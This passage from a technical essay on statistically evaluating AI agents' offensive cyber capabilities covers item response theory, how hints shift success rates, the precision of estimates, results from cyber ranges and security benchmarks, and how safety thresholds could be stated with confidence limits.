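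They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. The original wording gave these models an advantage of 18.7 percentage points, but gave none to models trained only on legitimate practice questions. The method missed models trained on the reworded questions. Among 47 public models, switching to reworded questions barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.997), because leaks had mostly raised the models' scores by similar amounts. The stable ranking is less reassuring for dangerous capability tests, because safety thresholds depend on a model's level of capability rather than its rank.

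For cyber tasks, the equivalent would be a new version of each challenge with the same weakness but different names, files and flag. Changing only the flag catches an agent that remembers the answer, but not one that remembers the method.

### Conditions to record before linking two laboratories' results

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Linking requires a longer record, preferably for every run:

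| Condition | What each laboratory should record |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version, reasoning setting, scaffold version, tools and instructions |
| Information | Full text of every hint, starting access, and any feedback during the run |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, time and money, which tokens count, how the scaffold shortens the agent's memory, and tokens used at success |
| Attempts | Number of runs and submissions, and the rule for choosing which tasks to rerun |
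| Ending | Success, cap reached, agent gave up, refusal, filter block or technical failure |
| Outside information | Internet access, the task's publication date and the end of the model's training data |
| Scoring | Exact task version, pass rule, treatment of refusals, and whether anyone checked how the agent succeeded |

When the records differ, one laboratory can rerun a few agents under the other's conditions, on tasks of different lengths and kinds, to estimate how much the results shift. If neither can do new runs but both saved how many tokens each success took, they can at least apply the smaller of their two token budgets to both sets of results.

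## How precise the estimates are and what they say about unaided success

Even if two laboratories match every condition, an estimate based on a few runs can easily be a logit too high or too low. The likely error depends on which tasks the evaluators choose and how many runs they do.

### Why even odds are the most informative

In the Rasch model, the information that one attempt gives about an agent's ability is

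information = P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of success. The value peaks at 0.25 when P is 50% and falls toward zero at both ends, because an outcome that was nearly certain hardly changes an estimate. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information, if the attempts are independent and the analyst knows the tasks' difficulties.

| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Attempts for a standard error of 0.5 logits |
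|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 25 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 44 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 84 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 204 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 404 |

Giving hints on hard tasks can make each attempt more statistically informative. If a hint raises an agent's chance of success from 2% to 50%, each attempt gives about 13 times as much information. The same hint would raise a 20% chance to 92%, and each attempt would then give less than half as much information as it would without the hint. Evaluators should therefore choose the hint level separately for weak and strong agents, or run several levels.

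In the two-parameter model, the information from an attempt is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the task's discrimination and P is the chance of success, so tasks with higher discrimination give more information. Hints may lower discrimination, as they did in the physics tutoring study. If a hint halved it, a hinted attempt with a 50% chance of success would give about 3 times as much information as an unaided attempt with a 2% chance, instead of 13 times.

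There is also a catch. Hinted attempts show how well the agent does with the hint, and the analyst has to subtract the hint effect to estimate how well it does without one. If the hint effect comes from separate runs, the errors combine:

SE(unaided)² = SE(hinted)² + SE(δ)²

For example, 20 hinted attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, give a standard error of 0.45 logits. If the hint effect has a standard error of 0.4, the standard error of the unaided estimate is 0.6. Reaching the same precision with unaided attempts at a 2% chance of success would take about 140 runs. Extra hinted attempts cannot bring the unaided estimate's standard error below 0.4, so beyond a certain point the money is better spent on measuring the hint effect.

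### What more runs, tasks and agents each add

An evaluator who can do 400 runs could run 40 tasks ten times each or 400 tasks once each. The better choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

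In this invented example, an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on half of all tasks of a given kind and a 10% chance on the other half. The table gives the standard error of its average success rate, in percentage points.

| Design | Error for these particular tasks | Error for all tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, once each | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| 40 tasks, ten times each | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 400 tasks, once each | 1.5 | 2.5 |

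Repeating the 40 tasks removes most of the uncertainty about performance on those tasks but little of the uncertainty about performance on others. The uncertainty about other tasks, shown in the right-hand column, usually matters more in a dangerous capability test because an attacker will not face the benchmark's own tasks.

Keller and colleagues applied their methods to 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, a family that includes the Rasch model with randomly varying difficulties. These gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions.

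Such a model also shows whether more runs or more tasks would make an estimate more precise. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning questions, one about small tables and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. Compared with the argument questions, results on the table questions were more consistent when a model repeated the same question, but varied more from one question to the next. Adding questions would therefore improve the table estimate more, while repeating runs would be relatively more useful for the argument estimate.

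Related tasks add less precision than the same number of independent tasks. AgentCyberRange's web track has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 applications, and an agent that can't log in to an application may miss every vulnerability in it. As an illustration, if outcomes within an application had a correlation of 0.2, the 110 vulnerabilities would give as much precision as about 48 independent ones.

Similarly, ten agents built on close relatives of one model give a less precise estimate of a hint's effect than ten agents built on unrelated models. If the errors in their estimated hint effects had a correlation of 0.3, averaging all ten would be as precise as averaging 2.7 independent estimates.

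Land and Bikel (2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*) guarded against this by choosing 114 models whose right and wrong answers had pairwise correlations below 0.8. They also dropped 1,685 questions, 8% of the total, on which all the generative models gave the same answer. With so many distinct models, they could find wrong answer keys by looking for questions on which stronger models disagreed with the key more often than weaker ones did. Of the 200 questions they ranked most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, according to a language model that reviewed the answers. With five or six agents, an analyst could hardly tell a broken task from a hard one this way.

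Results can also be related because they share a source. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Any bias in METR's tasks or grading would affect all 52. By a standard index of concentration, the 71 results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally represented sources.

### When IRT estimates become unreliable

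Simulations can show how well an estimation method works because the researchers know the true values. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) took question characteristics and the spread of model ability from six widely used language model benchmarks, used them to generate artificial results under three common IRT models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation tools. Two of the tools, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, are classical statistical methods. The other two, variational inference and a neural network method, scale more easily to large data sets.

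Across 18,000 simulated conditions, Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question characteristics when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. AI benchmarks often have both problems because they have far more questions and far fewer test-takers than the human tests for which psychologists developed IRT.

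The first half of the dilemma matters little for cyber suites, since a suite with 80 tasks is small enough for the slower classical methods. The second half is more serious, because a suite with six agents has very few test-takers, and they often form clusters of similar ability. The simulated results were also generated from an IRT model, which real agents may not follow, so errors on real data could be larger.

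*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses a check that needs no simulation. It ranks models by overall success rate and questions by how often models solve them, then measures how often individual results contradict the order that a one-parameter model implies. It accepts a rate of up to 0.3 for these inversions. An analyst could apply the same check to hint levels by counting how often an agent solves a task unaided but fails it with a hint.

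### A difficulty scale for 250 security tasks

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to a large set of defensive, agentic security tasks. Each agent receives a real software project with flaws that the researchers inserted, along with a description of the system and the threats it faces. The agent must find and repair the flaws without being told what or where they are. A repair counts only if it blocks the researchers' attacks and the software still works.

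Eleven agents made four attempts at each of 250 tasks, with an hour per attempt. The agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average success rate, 67.1%, but the fitted abilities of the top four agents have overlapping intervals. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted model predicts success rates of 77% for those four, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. In logits, the top group is about 0.8 above the middle group and 1.5 above the bottom one.

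The model places 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that the agent should solve each of them less than half the time. When the researchers refitted the model to 300 resampled versions of the data, 95% of the counts were between 48 and 78. So even with 11,000 attempts, the share of tasks this hard could be anywhere from 19% to 31%.

At least one agent solved 230 of the 250 tasks, including 46 of these 66. The other 20 get a finite difficulty only through an added assumption. The model also places every agent on a single scale, which is a simplification because Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Blocked requests also count as failures, which may make some tasks seem harder than they are.

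Making four attempts per task adds little precision, because attempts at the same task usually have the same result. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, failed all four on 68, and had mixed results on only 44. If every attempt had had an independent 64% chance of success, about 204 tasks would have had mixed results. The 1,000 attempts therefore provide about as much information about similar tasks as single attempts at 300 different tasks would. The standard error of the model's average success rate is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if all 1,000 attempts were independent.

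CWE-bench uses only one level of information. A second level, such as the type of weakness, would be worth adding for the hardest tasks, because the strongest agents would then have a useful mix of successes and failures. ZeroDayBench, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues list among related benchmarks, already has five levels but only 22 tasks.

### From a hinted success rate to an unaided one

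Suppose an agent solves 60% of a suite's tasks with a hint worth 1.9 logits. The log-odds of 60% are 0.4, and subtracting 1.9 gives −1.5, which corresponds to an unaided success rate of 18%. This calculation is illustrative, but 1.9 logits is the gain Claude Opus 4.8 made from full guidance in ProtoArena. The standard error of that gain was 0.41, so its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.7 logits. The unaided rate would be 33% if the hint were worth 1.1 logits and 9% if it were worth 2.7.

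That range allows for only one source of error. The next table adds others.

| Assumption | Predicted unaided success |
|---|---|
| The hint is worth exactly 1.9 logits | 18% |
| The hint effect could be off by 0.8 logits | 9% to 33% |
| The 60% also comes from only 20 independent runs | 6% to 43% |
| The prediction is for one new task, and hint effects vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 1 logit | 3% to 65% |
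| The 1.9 logits is an average across the suite, and the effect on a typical task is 2.9 | 8% |

Raising the number of hinted runs from 20 to 100 would narrow the third range only to 8–36%, because most of the remaining error comes from the estimate of the hint effect. The fourth row is probably the most realistic for a single task, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether the agent is dangerous. Predictions for the average across a large suite of tasks can be much better, since unusually helpful and unhelpful hints partly cancel out.

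The prediction also assumes that hints produce a constant shift, although ProtoArena's results fit about as well if hints multiply the success rate. With Claude Opus 4.8's multiple of 3.9, the predicted unaided rate is 15%, compared with 18% under the constant shift. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time with hints, the constant shift predicts 57% unaided and the multiple predicts 23%. The choice between these assumptions matters most for the strongest agents, which are the ones safety thresholds are about.

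Finally, the agent needs the same scaffold and token budget with and without the hint, and it must not know the solution already.

Evaluators can check these predictions on tasks that agents sometimes solve unaided. They would first write down the predicted unaided rates, using hint effects measured on other tasks, and then run every task at both hint levels from a fresh start. If the predictions are accurate, agents should solve about 18% of the tasks with a predicted rate of 18%. With 100 unaided runs, each on a different task, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 18% from 33%. The test should include some agents with hinted success rates near 90%, where the two rules disagree most.

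An evaluator who can do 100 unaided runs of the task doesn't need the prediction. If all 100 fail and the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%. Predictions from hinted runs are more useful when each run is expensive or when the relevant success rate is well below 1%, but the check above provides little evidence about whether the formula still works at rates that low.

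### Do the scores predict real danger?

A precise estimate of unaided success on a benchmark can still be a poor guide to what an agent could do to a real organisation. Cyber ranges resemble real attacks more closely because they require many connected steps. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* evaluates seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

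With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run at any token budget reached step 22, or 69% of the steps, but the institute estimates that this represents about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need, or 43% of the work. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the 7 steps.

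Even the length of the corporate attack is uncertain, because AISI has elsewhere estimated it at 20 hours rather than 14. At the steepness calculated from METR's tasks, that difference amounts to about 0.3 logits. The samples are also small. AISI averaged 15 runs for each of three older models up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 beyond that.

According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. This gain of about 1.25 logits could be chance, because its standard error is 0.95 even if the runs were independent. The newer version also completed the industrial range, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

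AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, gave a much clearer result. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs and that an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI says the simulated network's design had gone through threat modelling and a security review. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

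The setup error that gave the agents extra starting access was effectively a hint with an unknown effect. If the 12 successes were independent, the agent's success rate with that access is at least 78% with 95% confidence. If the access raised the success rate by 1.9 logits, for example, the lower limit without it would be 35%, and if it raised the rate by 4 logits, the limit would be 6%.

The models might have succeeded every time even without the head start, so these figures don't mean that they would probably have failed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, its failures show that the access alone was not enough. Rerunning the range with the error corrected would settle whether the models needed the head start, and even a few runs would be informative if they still succeeded.

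Zero Energy is a single task and had no active defenders, so more runs of it would not show how the models do on other networks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless took the result to mean that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

Success against real software is more direct evidence. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in what was then the latest release of a widely used open-source database system, and developed a working exploit for it. This shows that the agent's skills are not limited to artificial environments, though it does not establish how often the agent would succeed against a defended organisation.

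Danger can also come from people who use AI as an assistant. RAND measured this kind of help in a trial with 157 participants. The results help show whether AI makes attackers with little expertise more dangerous, but not how much a hint helps an agent.

A trial of this size also has limited precision. Suppose, hypothetically, that 157 people attempt one task, half of them with AI. If 40% succeed with AI and 20% without it, the estimated effect of the help is about 1.0 logit, with a standard error of 0.36, similar to the standard errors of ProtoArena's hint effects.

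### Thresholds with a hint level and a margin of error

A developer could state its safety threshold in terms of these estimates. For example, it might promise to add safeguards unless the 95% upper limit on an agent's unaided success rate is below 20% for a named set of tasks and a stated token budget. To meet that condition on the IRT scale, the agent's ability would have to be at least 1.4 logits below the difficulty of a typical unaided task, even after allowing for the margin of error.

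The agent with an estimated unaided rate of 18% would not pass, because its upper limit is 33%. With a standard error of 0.41 logits, an agent would pass only if its estimated rate were about 10% or lower. The developer could also set an early warning based on hinted results. An agent that succeeds half the time with a hint worth 2 logits has a predicted unaided rate of 12%, and evaluators could see hinted successes well before they had enough unaided ones to measure that rate directly.

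OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability is not written in this form. It has two alternative conditions. The table compares one of them, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, with what a statistical version would need.

| Element | OpenAI's wording | What a statistical version would specify |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | A set of tasks, or a rule for choosing them |
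| Help | "without human intervention" | The exact hint level and starting access |
| Success | "can identify and develop" | A success rate, a budget and a number of attempts |
| Certainty | No stated level | A confidence limit |

The wording allows no human help, but it doesn't specify how much information the agent has at the start. OpenAI deals with uncertainty in its assessment instead. Before releasing Astra, it wrote that preliminary test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. This follows the same logic as an upper confidence limit, but without a number. The two thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum found in its members' policies are also described in words, with no success rate or margin of error.

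The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts on one target are not independent, so the true figure would usually be lower, but a threshold based on single attempts could still understate the danger.

Using the upper limit also gives developers a reason to test well. A small or noisy test has a high upper limit, so the developer would have to add safeguards or do more runs. If the rule required safeguards only when the lower limit exceeded 20%, a developer could avoid them by doing fewer runs.
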